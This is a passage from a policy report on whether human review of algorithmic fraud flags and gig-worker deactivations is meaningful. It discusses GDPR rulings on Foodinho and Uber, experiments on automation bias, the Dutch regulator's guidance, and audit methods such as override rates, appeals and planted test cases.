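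Whether review comes before or after suspension also affects who loses money when review is slow. When a reviewer has to approve a suspension first, a backlog keeps suspected fraudsters on the road, which costs the platform money and gives it a reason to hire enough reviewers. If the software suspends first, the same backlog costs the platform much less, and the driver loses a day's income for each day in the queue. The platform then has little reason to make review fast, even if the review is honest and careful.

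A reasonable compromise would be to let software suspend accounts only for urgent safety risks, and to lift each suspension automatically after, say, 24 hours unless a reviewer has confirmed it. A review backlog would then burden the platform instead of prolonging workers' suspensions. The short suspension would still be an automated decision, so the platform would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as necessity for the contract. It could make that argument much more easily for suspending a suspected impostor than for suspending a driver over a detour.

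### Foodinho in Italy

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, had earlier fined the delivery platform Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish company Glovo, over automated decisions. However, the Garante asked for human involvement at a different point.

In June 2021 the Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million. Its software gave each courier an "excellence score", based partly on customers' feedback and on how the courier worked. Couriers with high scores could book shifts before the others, and another algorithm assigned the orders within a shift. A courier with a low score could therefore keep an open account but find the good shifts already taken.

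Three months earlier, the Amsterdam District Court had found no proof that Ola's scores significantly affected drivers. Unlike the Ola drivers, the Garante could inspect Foodinho's systems and trace how scores affected shifts. It found that the scoring excluded some couriers from work opportunities.

The Garante objected that Foodinho had not given couriers the safeguards in Article 22(3) of the GDPR, including human intervention on request, and ordered it to provide them. It also told Foodinho to check its algorithms for errors and to prevent customer feedback from leading to discrimination. The order did not require a person to approve each score or shift in advance. That is probably sensible for scores, which change constantly, but it leaves couriers to notice problems and complain. The Dutch authority, by contrast, said a human should have looked at Uber's decisions first.

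Foodinho challenged the fine. A court in Milan annulled it as excessive, but in September 2023 Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, overturned that judgment and sent the case back.

By then the Garante was investigating Foodinho again. In October 2022 Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old courier, had died in a road accident in Florence while delivering for Glovo. The next day Glovo messaged him that it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. It apologised and called the message a mistake. Anyone who knew Galassi had died would have seen that the message was wrong, but a reviewer who saw only an undelivered order might have approved it.

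In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. Three years after its first order, it again found that the company used automated scoring and order allocation without providing for human intervention or a right to contest decisions. It also banned the company from using facial recognition to check couriers' identities. The litigation over the first fine may have reduced the pressure to comply. Foodinho's fines were also small compared with Uber's, with the second about 0.6% of the one the Dutch authority imposed in 2026.

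## Experiments on people who check machine recommendations

No published study appears to have observed platform reviewers deciding whether to deactivate a worker. Research on deactivation mostly examines it from the drivers' perspective. For example, *FareShare* (2025) presents a tool that helps labour organisers estimate a deactivated driver's lost wages, and describes human review at Uber and Lyft as happening "occasionally".

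The evidence on why reviewers follow flags therefore comes from experiments on people who do similar work, such as fraud analysts, doctors, recruiters and social workers. Unlike the Amsterdam judges, the researchers in many of these experiments know which recommendations were wrong, so they can distinguish people who agree with accurate recommendations from people who would agree with any recommendation.

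### Fraud analysts with and without a risk score

Reviewing a suspicious purchase is probably the closest task to reviewing a flagged driver. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested three professional fraud analysts on past purchases from a large online merchant. The merchant's software gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. It approves purchases below 500, rejects those above 617, and sends most of the rest to analysts. An analyst can approve the purchase, reject it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who typically does more research or contacts the customer.

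The researchers first showed the analysts only the details of each purchase. They then added the score, and finally an explanation listing the six features that had influenced the score most. Under each condition, the analysts saw 500 purchases, about 15% of them fraudulent, as in the merchant's real queue.

With the score, the analysts' accuracy rose from 77% to 82%, and the share of legitimate purchases they wrongly rejected fell from 19% to 12%. They caught about half of the fraud with or without it. This is some evidence against the simple view that people become harsher once they know a machine has flagged a case. However, a low score can also reassure an analyst, whereas a flag on a driver's account contains only an accusation.

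Escalations fell from 5.9% of purchases to 2.2%. This is more worrying for drivers, because escalation is the step at which someone might contact the customer. The drop also seems to explain most of the time saved. The average decision took 28 seconds less with the score, and about 22 of those seconds came from having fewer escalations, because the researchers added ten minutes for each one.

The explanations made the analysts slower and more confident, but not more accurate. The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 36% with one type of explanation. They also saw explanations built from irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the purchase's timestamp. They rated this information as poor, but their accuracy barely changed. If a platform shows its reviewers the reasons for a flag, they may therefore become more confident without making better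 decisions.

Three analysts is a very small sample, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could explain some of the improvement. In an earlier experiment with the same three analysts, accuracy instead fell from 62% to 51% when they saw the score (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021, *How can I choose an explainer?*). Half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, so 51% is about what random guessing would achieve.

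Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the artificial fraud rate caused part of the difference, because analysts used to seeing little fraud will approve too many cases when half are fraudulent. The reverse could happen on a platform if an update made the flags much less accurate and nobody told the reviewers, who might keep confirming flags at the old rate.

### How often a wrong recommendation changes a right answer

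Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Medical researchers have since adopted a stricter measure, counting the cases in which someone first answers correctly alone, then switches to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong recommendation.

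In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this measure with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this first alone, then at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a time limit for half of the images.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct judgment about 7% of the time. Earlier medical studies had reported rates between 6% and 11%. Under time pressure, the experts relied more on the AI and the errors from these reversals were larger, but the reversals were not more frequent. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

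The experiment covers one task in one specialty. Some experts might have changed their estimates after two weeks even if they had received no advice, so the AI may not have caused every reversal.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants worked through descriptions of medical emergencies, and an AI recommendation appeared partway through some of them. In 34 instances, a participant ended up with the same wrong answer as the AI, but in 26 of those the participant had chosen that answer before the recommendation appeared. The AI could therefore have caused at most eight of the errors. Nobody could calculate this figure for a typical platform reviewer, who sees the flag first and never records an independent answer, so it is easy to mistake a shared error for deference.

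A reviewer who uses the same data as the software can also miss the same innocent explanation. Greater scepticism of the software would help little, because the reviewer would still lack the fact that clears the driver.

The choice of participants also affects whether a study finds automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowdworkers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Platform reviewers could resemble either group. Like the experts, they do the work every day, but contractors judged mainly on speed have much the same incentives as crowdworkers.

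### People who override too often

Some people instead ignore good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the largest experiment with professionals discussed here, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task.

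About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of AI had produced them.

Participants mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. The Commission's own summary, by the EU Policy Lab (2025), emphasises this finding, which can give the impression that participants followed whatever the AI recommended, but the paper concludes that they were averse to the algorithm.

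Participants constantly overrode the AI, but it still influenced whom they chose. Those who decided alone favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men, reflecting that AI's bias.

This makes it hard to judge reviewers by how often they disagree with the software. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), for example, uses the documented frequency of rejections to assess whether human oversight of a welfare system is nominal. But a reviewer who cleared half of all flagged drivers at random would override the software 50% of the time and protect honest drivers no better than fraudsters.

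Gaudeul and colleagues also discuss *selective adherence*, which means following a machine's advice mainly when it fits what one already believes, and cite a 2023 article on it by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc. For instance, a reviewer who distrusts immigrants might accept a weak flag against a driver with a foreign name but question the same flag against someone else. The experiment gives this idea only mixed support. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, but they also report that those preferences had about the same influence on people who had no AI.

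The comparison with deactivation is imperfect. Participants who rejected the AI's recommendation risked a little money, whereas a reviewer who rejects a fraud flag may be held responsible for the fraud. Platform reviewers are therefore probably more deferential to the system than these recruiters and bankers.

Other studies disagree about whether human overrides improve on the machine. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters who picked from AI-recommended candidates produced fairer shortlists by gender than the AI alone, scoring 0.79 compared with at most 0.70, though searching by hand without recommendations scored 0.81. But in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), experts who worked with a language-processing model under time pressure scored at least 9.5 points lower than the model alone on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both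 missed cases and false alarms. They often rejected the model's correct answers, and when the model was wrong, they were right at most 28% of the time.

Repetitive review does not always lead people to approve whatever they are shown. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes a Google review queue in which human raters decided that roughly 90% of reports concerned content that broke no rule. These raters presumably expect most reports to be wrong. Reviewers who have learned that nearly every flag is right have less reason to look closely and will tend to miss the exceptions.

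### Why reviewers confirm flags

Trust in the machine is the most familiar explanation for why reviewers miss its errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves and planted errors in some. People with favourable attitudes towards AI missed more of the errors than sceptics did. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make participants more careful later, but they received no feedback, so some may not have noticed the errors.

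Catching errors also depended on knowledge. Participants caught 82% of simple errors in copying a number, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the rules for counting emissions to detect. A platform reviewer might similarly notice at once that a selfie belongs to a different account, but miss that the platform's rules allowed a cancellation.

A reviewer who understands the rules may still lack *independent information*, meaning relevant facts that the software did not use. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the best evidence that such information helps. It describes a randomised trial on 4,681 reports of possible child abuse or neglect in one American county, where teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 predicting the child's risk of entering foster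 care.

The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of these decisions, but did not follow it mechanically. Children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% compared with the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, though they could not test this directly.

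The score came from past welfare records, while the workers also had the new allegation and could discuss what had changed in the family. According to the researchers' analysis of meeting notes, the score seems to have drawn attention to that kind of information. A reviewer who sees only a driver's match score and cancellation count has nothing comparable to add. The trial took place in one county with a voluntary tool, so it does not show that every well-informed team will do this well.

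Workload alone can make human review nominal, even when no machine makes a recommendation. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments on consumer debts, mostly against people who never respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff spend about four minutes on each case and must check more than a dozen requirements against some 55 pages of documents. Research assistants who used the researchers' own checklist took 14 minutes on average.

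The court rejected none of 92 randomly sampled requests on the grounds the researchers checked, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. The court's staff had no AI recommendation to defer to, but they had too little time and usually heard only the creditor's side. A deactivation reviewer may similarly see a complaint without the driver's answer.

Reviewers also respond to how much work each answer creates. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also changed fewer suggestions that were already right. But if a platform's reviewers can confirm a flag with one click and must write a paragraph to reject it, they are likely to deactivate more wrongly flagged drivers.

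### The price of each mistake

A reviewer with enough time and information can still confirm most flags for fear of the consequences of clearing a fraudster. None of the experiments here tests that fear directly. The closest is *Don't blame me* (2026), in which 274 people supervised a simulated drone, some with decision support. The amount of responsibility they assigned to the AI or its developer did not differ between conditions. Clearing a driver who later commits fraud is a different situation because the reviewer's name is on the decision.

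The fraud experiment does show how an employer's priorities can make a lenient reviewer look bad. Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the analysts' performance partly by the revenue they cost the merchant. With advice from the analysts, the researchers counted a missed fraud as a loss of 3 times the purchase's value, and the rejection of an honest customer as a loss of 0.8 times its value. An analyst who wants to minimise the total should reject a purchase whenever the probability of fraud exceeds

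0.8 ÷ (3 + 0.8) ≈ 21%.

At that threshold, almost four out of five such customers are honest. In practice, about 58% of the purchases the analysts rejected were legitimate, even with the score on the screen.

The same calculation applies to drivers. Suppose a platform loses €300 if it keeps a fraudster and €30 if it has to replace an honest driver. It should deactivate anyone with more than about a 9% chance of being a fraudster. If the platform also had to pay the €3,000 that an honest driver loses, the threshold would rise to 91%. These figures are invented, but they show that a competent reviewer could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence, depending only on who pays for a wrongful deactivation.

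A reviewer who applies a 9% threshold may be assessing every case carefully, but to the driver the result looks much like nominal review, because almost any suspicion is enough to uphold a deactivation. The remedy is different, since closer attention to each file would change few outcomes.

Employees may be reluctant to challenge such priorities. In follow-up interviews and workshops, thirteen of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment said they saw their role as representing their employer and would put the company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also complained that nobody told them whether their past decisions had been right. A platform reviewer who hears about every missed fraudster, but never about the honest drivers who gave up and left, would learn to be stricter.

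### Reviewers who read a language model's summary

Platforms could save reviewers time by having a language model read the file for them. Worledge and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with 66 law students, who checked debt cases against a list of legal requirements. Half the students saw a model's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations linked to the original documents.

The students with the model were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent about a quarter less time on each requirement. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the model's mistakes. The gains were largest when they had to search many pages for a particular fact. The students had up to ten minutes per case, much more than court staff spend, so the result may not hold for people under more time pressure.

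The quotations probably helped because a student could check a claim without rereading the whole file. They are less useful for catching omissions. If a summary accurately quotes three complaints about a driver but leaves out the driver's reply, every quotation will pass the check.

The British government has tested summaries without such links. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a pilot in which a language model summarised transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to more than 50 pages. Caseworkers with the summaries reviewed the transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, and a sample of their decisions was about as good as a comparison group's.

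However, specialists had checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot tested caseworkers only with good summaries and does not show whether they would notice a bad one. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but such self-reports are weak evidence.

The government's main safeguard is that a person still decides. In *Asylum*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question about faulty summaries, Norris (2026) explains that decision-makers cannot use the tool to decide a claim. This formally rules out a solely automated decision, but a caseworker who relies on a summary that omits a threat to the applicant's life could still refuse the claim because of the omission.

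### What training can change

None of these studies tested a training programme, so any conclusion about training is inferred from the causes. Training should help most with gaps in knowledge. A platform can teach its reviewers how the fraud rules work and which innocent behaviour tends to trigger them. It may also reduce excessive trust by including flags it knows to be wrong, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. It would need to tell the reviewers afterwards which flags these were.

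Training can't give reviewers missing evidence or more time, and it can do little about a manager who investigates every time a reviewer clears a fraudster but ignores every wrongful deactivation. Fixing these problems requires changing the reviewer's job. Reviewers need access to the trip records, a way to contact the driver, a quota that leaves time to use both, and an assurance that clearing drivers will not count against their performance.

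*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also suggests having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the recommendation. This would show how often the software changes their minds, but is harder to arrange when every case in the queue was flagged. As with selfie checks, the platform would have to mix in unflagged accounts, which makes more sense for a regular sample than for every case.

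It also suggests asking reviewers for a written reason whether they agree or disagree with the software. The experiment by Beck and colleagues gives some support for making both answers take the same effort. A hurried reviewer could still paste the same sentence into every file, so someone would have to audit a sample of the agreements.

An auditor can often establish whether a selfie shows the right driver, but will find it much harder to judge whether three complaints about rudeness justify closing an account, because two careful people might disagree. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the same difficulty about fairness in hiring, where it is hard to tell whether a machine has unduly influenced the person overseeing it because there is no agreed correct outcome.

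## The Dutch regulator's test for meaningful human intervention

In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority published guidance on how companies should organise human review of algorithmic decisions, thirteen months before it announced its largest fine on Uber. The guidance, unlike the EU guidelines of 2018, consists largely of questions that a company, or anyone auditing it, can ask about a particular team of reviewers.

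The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens invited comments from companies, public bodies and researchers on its draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) from 6 March to 6 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority opened consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* (2025). The final version has the same four parts as the draft, which cover people, technology and design, process, and governance.

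Several respondents asked what legal force the guidance would have. The authority's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), describes the final version as practical and educational. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) makes it sound like a regulation by using verbs such as "mandates" and "demands". A poor answer to one of the authority's questions does not itself breach the GDPR, and a court could read Article 22 differently from the authority. But the authority enforces the GDPR against Uber, so Uber has good reason to prepare its answers.

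The guidance does not specify when an outcome counts as a "decision" or when it affects someone significantly, so a platform could follow it for permanent deactivations and still argue that a two-day suspension needs no reviewer. The authority's dealings with the Dutch government suggest that it would resist this argument. In advice on Article 22, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that software may select people as risks without a specific law if a person then meaningfully assesses the consequences. In a letter to the tax authority two weeks after the guidance, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) required meaningful human intervention before such a selection has significant effects. If the same condition applied to platforms, a fraud flag could send a driver's file to a reviewer but could not block the account for long by itself.

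### The four parts at a deactivation desk

A team that reviews flags for cancellation fraud might consider a driver who has collected 40 cancellation fees in a month, mostly at an airport.

The part on people covers what a reviewer can add to the software's output. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a warehouse worker whom an algorithm flags for clocking in late, when a reviewer could quickly see that the worker had a dentist appointment. In another example, a delivery company's software selects complaints by the customer's rating, and a reviewer checks whether each complaint is specific, since a vague one may be an attempt to harass the courier. The reviewer at the cancellation desk would need the pickup locations, the messages between driver and passengers, and a way to ask the driver what happened, because with none of these the reviewer can only count the 40 fees again.

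The authority also asks whether reviewers could decide a case without the algorithm and whether they know how often it makes mistakes. A company can test this by having reviewers decide several cases before they see the algorithm's output, which the authority calls *cognitive forcing*. The authority is also wary of pressure from the employer, and describes an insurance intermediary who tells reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

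More information is not always better. Asking drivers for an explanation can worry them, and reviewers may bring prejudices that the software lacks.

Technology and design mostly concern the reviewer's screen. A risk score shown in red can lead the reviewer to presume guilt before reading anything, and a label such as "potential fraudster" can bias the judgment that follows. A score of 0.5 means little unless the reviewer knows what it measures and how it compares with other scores. For the airport driver, "40 paid cancellations in 210 accepted trips; the average at this airport is 25" would be much better than "cancellation fraud: 0.87" in red, because it gives the reviewer something to investigate. If the only buttons are confirm and reject, the reviewer cannot choose a warning or another week of observation. To keep the work from becoming routine, the authority also suggests mixing in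 randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select.

The part on process covers timing, workload and authority. The regulator sets no minimum time per case, since the right amount depends on the decision, but it asks about daily quotas and the number of cases each person handles. An auditor can check the workload before opening any files. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs cannot exceed the time the reviewers have. Suppose the desk receives 2,880 flags a month and a proper investigation takes 15 minutes, for a total of 720 hours. Two reviewers with 120 hours each can spend an average of only five minutes per case, whatever their manual requires. Patent offices provide some evidence of the effect. When a promotion cuts the hours examiners have for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are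 on average less valid.

Reviewers may have the formal power to overrule the software but not the practical power. The authority describes a manager who sees at once that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to change the system. In Poland, job centre staff could correct an algorithm's classification of unemployed people but rarely did. Their handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and a trainer told them that the ministry would check. The European Data Protection Supervisor's report *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) adds that some local managers discouraged or forbade corrections. An auditor examining driver deactivations should therefore ask whether a reviewer needs a manager's approval to clear a driver but not to deactivate one.

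Governance concerns who remains responsible. The regulator wants a documented policy, a test of the whole process with reviewers before launch, training, and monitoring that leads to changes. If reviewers keep clearing airport drivers, for instance, someone should correct the rule that flags them. An organisation may have to use its documents to prove that its human review is meaningful. According to the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, one of the regulator's concerns about the tax authority's risk selection was that meaningful human intervention was sometimes absent or could not yet be demonstrated. Uber lost much of its 2023 appeal because it lacked similar evidence.

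### What respondents objected to

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), an anonymous summary of the responses, reports a serious criticism of human review itself. Respondents warned that companies could blame individual reviewers for errors that come from broader choices. The reviewer's involvement then makes the system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account. For example, a manager who sets a fraud threshold so low that it catches thousands of honest drivers bears more of the blame than a reviewer who has five minutes per case and fails to clear some of them. Respondents suggested dividing responsibilities explicitly, putting a senior person in charge of the process, and training managers as well as reviewers. The draft already warned against leaving responsibility with the reviewer alone, but that warning does little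 if the reviewer's name is the only one in the platform's records.

Some respondents thought human intervention could not be meaningful when nobody can explain the algorithm in terms people understand. This seems too strong for many deactivations, because a reviewer can investigate whether a driver faked cancellations without knowing why the software flagged them. But the objection is right when the reviewer sees only a score, such as "high risk", and no alleged act, because there is then nothing to check.

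Other respondents said an algorithm should not give the reviewer a finished decision, and wanted people to intervene earlier. The draft partly supports this view, since it treats merely checking the final output as less meaningful. A platform could show the airport driver's trips without a verdict and ask the reviewer what happened. This would reduce the verdict's influence, though a reviewer who knows that the queue contains only drivers under suspicion will still guess what the verdict was.

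Respondents also asked whether a company that buys its software can make the developer provide what reviewers need. Platforms may use face-check software from outside developers, so the answer could determine whether a reviewer sees a score, a threshold or only the word "failed".

A more modest proposal was to let reviewers record their disagreements with the algorithm, which would greatly help auditors. If a reviewer disputes 50 flags and a manager reinstates all 50 flags, the final outcomes look the same as if the reviewer had never objected. With a log of disagreements, an auditor would know that the reviewer was paying attention but lacked the authority to overturn the flags.

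In its published response, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) argued that a human's mere presence is not enough and that intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable". The authority would almost certainly agree, but measuring whether intervention has these qualities is harder, and the EDPS wrote in September 2025 that standard metrics were still urgently needed.

### The override rate

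In the draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests counting how often reviewers reject the algorithm's outcome, as a starting point for further investigation. A platform can take this number straight from its records, but it can mislead readers who don't know how accurate the algorithm's flags are.

Take a platform with 100,000 drivers, of whom 1% commit fraud. Its software catches 90% of the 1,000 fraudsters and wrongly flags 2% of the 99,000 honest drivers. That produces 900 correct flags and 1,980 wrong ones, the 2,880 cases in the desk's queue. Now suppose reviewers uphold 98% of the flags, or 2,822. Even if they uphold every correct flag, at least

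2,822 − 900 = 1,922

of the drivers they deactivate are honest. Software that is right about 98% of honest drivers sounds accurate, but honest drivers are so numerous that their flags outnumber the fraudsters'.

If better software wrongly flags only 0.01% of honest drivers, about 10 of its roughly 910 flags are wrong. If reviewers uphold 99% of the flags, they clear about nine drivers, all of whom could be honest.

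| | 2% of honest drivers flagged | 0.01% of honest drivers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong flags | 1,980 | About 10 |
| Override rate of a perfect reviewer | 69% | 1% |
| Override rate in the example | 2% | 1% |
| Honest drivers deactivated | 1,922 to 1,980 | 1 to 10 |

So the team with the lower override rate may be making almost no mistakes, while the other team deactivates almost every honest driver in its queue. Reviewers who cleared nine drivers at random would also have an override rate of 1%, but all nine would probably be fraudsters.

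A similar problem affects an audit of VioGén, the software Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. According to the EDPS, officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS sensibly treats this as a reason to ask questions rather than as proof of deference. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) is stricter, saying that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". That is a good rule when the operator has reviewed thousands of cases, but not when they have reviewed a few dozen. If 1% of flags are wrong, a perfect reviewer who sees 50 of them has about a 61% chance of finding nothing to override.

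An auditor can probably best estimate the flags' accuracy by thoroughly investigating a random sample of them and contacting the drivers. In the example with 2,880 flags, a sample of 200 should contain about 138 wrong ones, which is more than enough to show that a 2% override rate is far too low. But the auditor must look beyond the file the reviewer saw.

Platforms can use sampling to audit reviewers, but not to replace them. According to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), considers spot checks insufficient in its draft guidance because they leave some decisions unchecked.

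A platform can also raise its override rate without helping any honest driver. It could lower the threshold so that the software adds 1,000 absurd flags, such as flags for a single cancelled trip. If reviewers clear all of these, the override rate rises from 2% to about 27%, but the same 1,922 honest drivers lose their accounts. Auditors should therefore compare override rates separately for each type of flag and track changes to the flagging rules.

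An auditor who has investigated a sample of flags can learn more by counting four outcomes separately. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes this for people who check software that reads financial documents. For deactivations, the four outcomes are a wrong flag the reviewer rejects, a wrong flag the reviewer accepts, a correct flag the reviewer rejects, and an unclear case the reviewer escalates.

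### Time, evidence and contact with the driver

Time per case is most useful for showing that a meaningful review did not happen. If a file contains 40 disputed trips and the median decision takes 20 seconds, reviewers can't have examined the trips. A longer time proves little, because the reviewer may have been answering email with the file open. A platform could also disable the "confirm" button for three minutes, which would raise the median without making anyone read more.

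A short review can also be adequate. A reviewer needs only seconds to see that a selfie shows a different person, and if the software improves, reviewers should spend less time looking for its mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this trade-off. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a tenfold fall in the error rate reduces the optimal checking time by about 12 minutes. A reviewer who wrongly believes that the software has improved tenfold will cut the same 12 minutes, but may let through ten times as many errors. Review times alone can't show whether the software has improved or the reviewer only believes it has, so a sudden drop should prompt a new check of the flags' accuracy.

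A log of which records the reviewer opened is better evidence. Lijo also tested AI reviewers that checked figures in short business reports against company filings. When Lijo told a reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the reports instead of none. The extra errors came entirely from reduced effort. People may behave differently, but the experiment suggests that an auditor should find the record that would have cleared the driver and check whether the reviewer opened it.

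Reviewers who know about the log can open every tab without reading any of them. The log is also useless if the platform puts everything on one page, and it cannot reveal evidence the platform never collected, such as a passenger's spoken request to cancel.

Contact with the worker seems to have decided one of the four cases in the 2023 appeal against Uber, and workers can confirm whether it took place. An auditor could count how many drivers the platform contacted before deactivating them and how many of their answers changed the result. The second number is more important, because a platform could send every driver an automatic request for comments at 3 a.m., with a deadline of noon, and report that it had contacted all of them. A low rate of contact among reinstated drivers is no cause for concern, since some good reviews need no contact, for instance when location data already clear the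 driver.

Data on agreement, review time and evidence are more informative in combination. In 2019 the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). A reviewer who upholds 99% of accurate flags would pass this test if the records show what the reviewer examined. But a platform can fill the records with stock phrases, so an auditor would have to compare some of the records with the files.

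### What successful appeals prove

Appeals give information about mistakes the platform itself concedes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) works out what one can infer from such concessions for posts that a social network removes. The paper is purely theoretical, and all three authors work at Meta.

Their main point is that reversals give a minimum number of wrongful removals, not an estimate. Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals are wrong, removes one million posts, and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. Then at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, and the platform missed its target. This holds even though people who appeal are unrepresentative, because further appeals could only raise the number. The conclusion would fail only if more than about 36% of the reversals were mistakes or favours.

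A low number of reversals does not show that the original decisions were correct. In the example of 2,822 deactivations, suppose that only 200 drivers appeal and the platform reinstates 150. The platform could claim that 95% of its decisions were correct, although at least 68% of the deactivated drivers were honest. Drivers may not appeal because they have found other work, or because the message told them the decision was final. A platform can also reduce reversals by making the appeal form hard to find, or by sending appeals to a team that uses the same records and rules as the original reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues note that such shared blind spots reduce reversals without improving decisions.

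Counting only reversals based on the original evidence is too narrow for judging a team that reviews deactivations. If a driver wins an appeal with a police notice about a closed bridge, the original reviewer may have decided correctly on the file but perhaps should have asked the driver for an explanation. An auditor should record these cases separately, because they measure how much the platform loses by not contacting drivers first. The auditor should also match each reversal to its original deactivation. If the platform divides March's reversals by March's deactivations, a sudden rise in deactivations will make the error rate look lower while the appeals are still pending.

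### Planted cases

The most direct test is to give reviewers cases with known answers. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this "mystery shopping". A company plants misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers notice. The EDPS describes a similar practice at airports, called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times. Screeners learn immediately whether they missed one.

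A deactivation desk could test its reviewers on copies of old files in which a thorough investigation has established whether the driver committed fraud, since a test should not put a real driver's account at risk. The files must cover fraudsters as well as honest drivers, because otherwise a reviewer who cleared everyone would get a perfect score.

An auditor needs only a few test cases to detect gross failures. The reviewers who uphold 98% of flags in the example wrongly confirm at least 97% of the flags against honest drivers, so they would probably fail 19 or 20 out of 20 such cases. Showing that reviewers are good takes many more cases. If they correctly clear 60 out of 60, the auditor can be 95% confident only that they would wrongly confirm fewer than about 5% of similar flags.

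The planted mistakes need to be similar to the platform's real ones. Otherwise, a platform can plant obvious ones, such as a flag on an account with no trips, and report an excellent detection rate even though its real errors involve airport queues and ambiguous complaints. Reviewers may also recognise the planted files by an odd date or account number, or warn one another. An outside auditor should choose the cases and base them on errors that drivers have actually suffered.

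Paired cases would come closest to testing whether review is nominal. The auditor could give comparable reviewers the same file with and without a message in which the passenger asks the driver to cancel. If reviewers uphold the flag equally often either way, the message does not influence them. The auditor could also present a file with and without the fraud flag to measure how much the flag changes the decision. A platform could run this experiment in a week, and the results would be much better evidence than a statement that its specialists review every case.

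The Dutch authority warns that reviewers who feel closely monitored may become less willing to challenge the algorithm openly. The platform can reduce this risk by counting the honest drivers whose deactivations reviewers wrongly confirmed, as well as the fraudsters they missed, and by using the results mainly to improve training and the software.

### When a second reviewer helps

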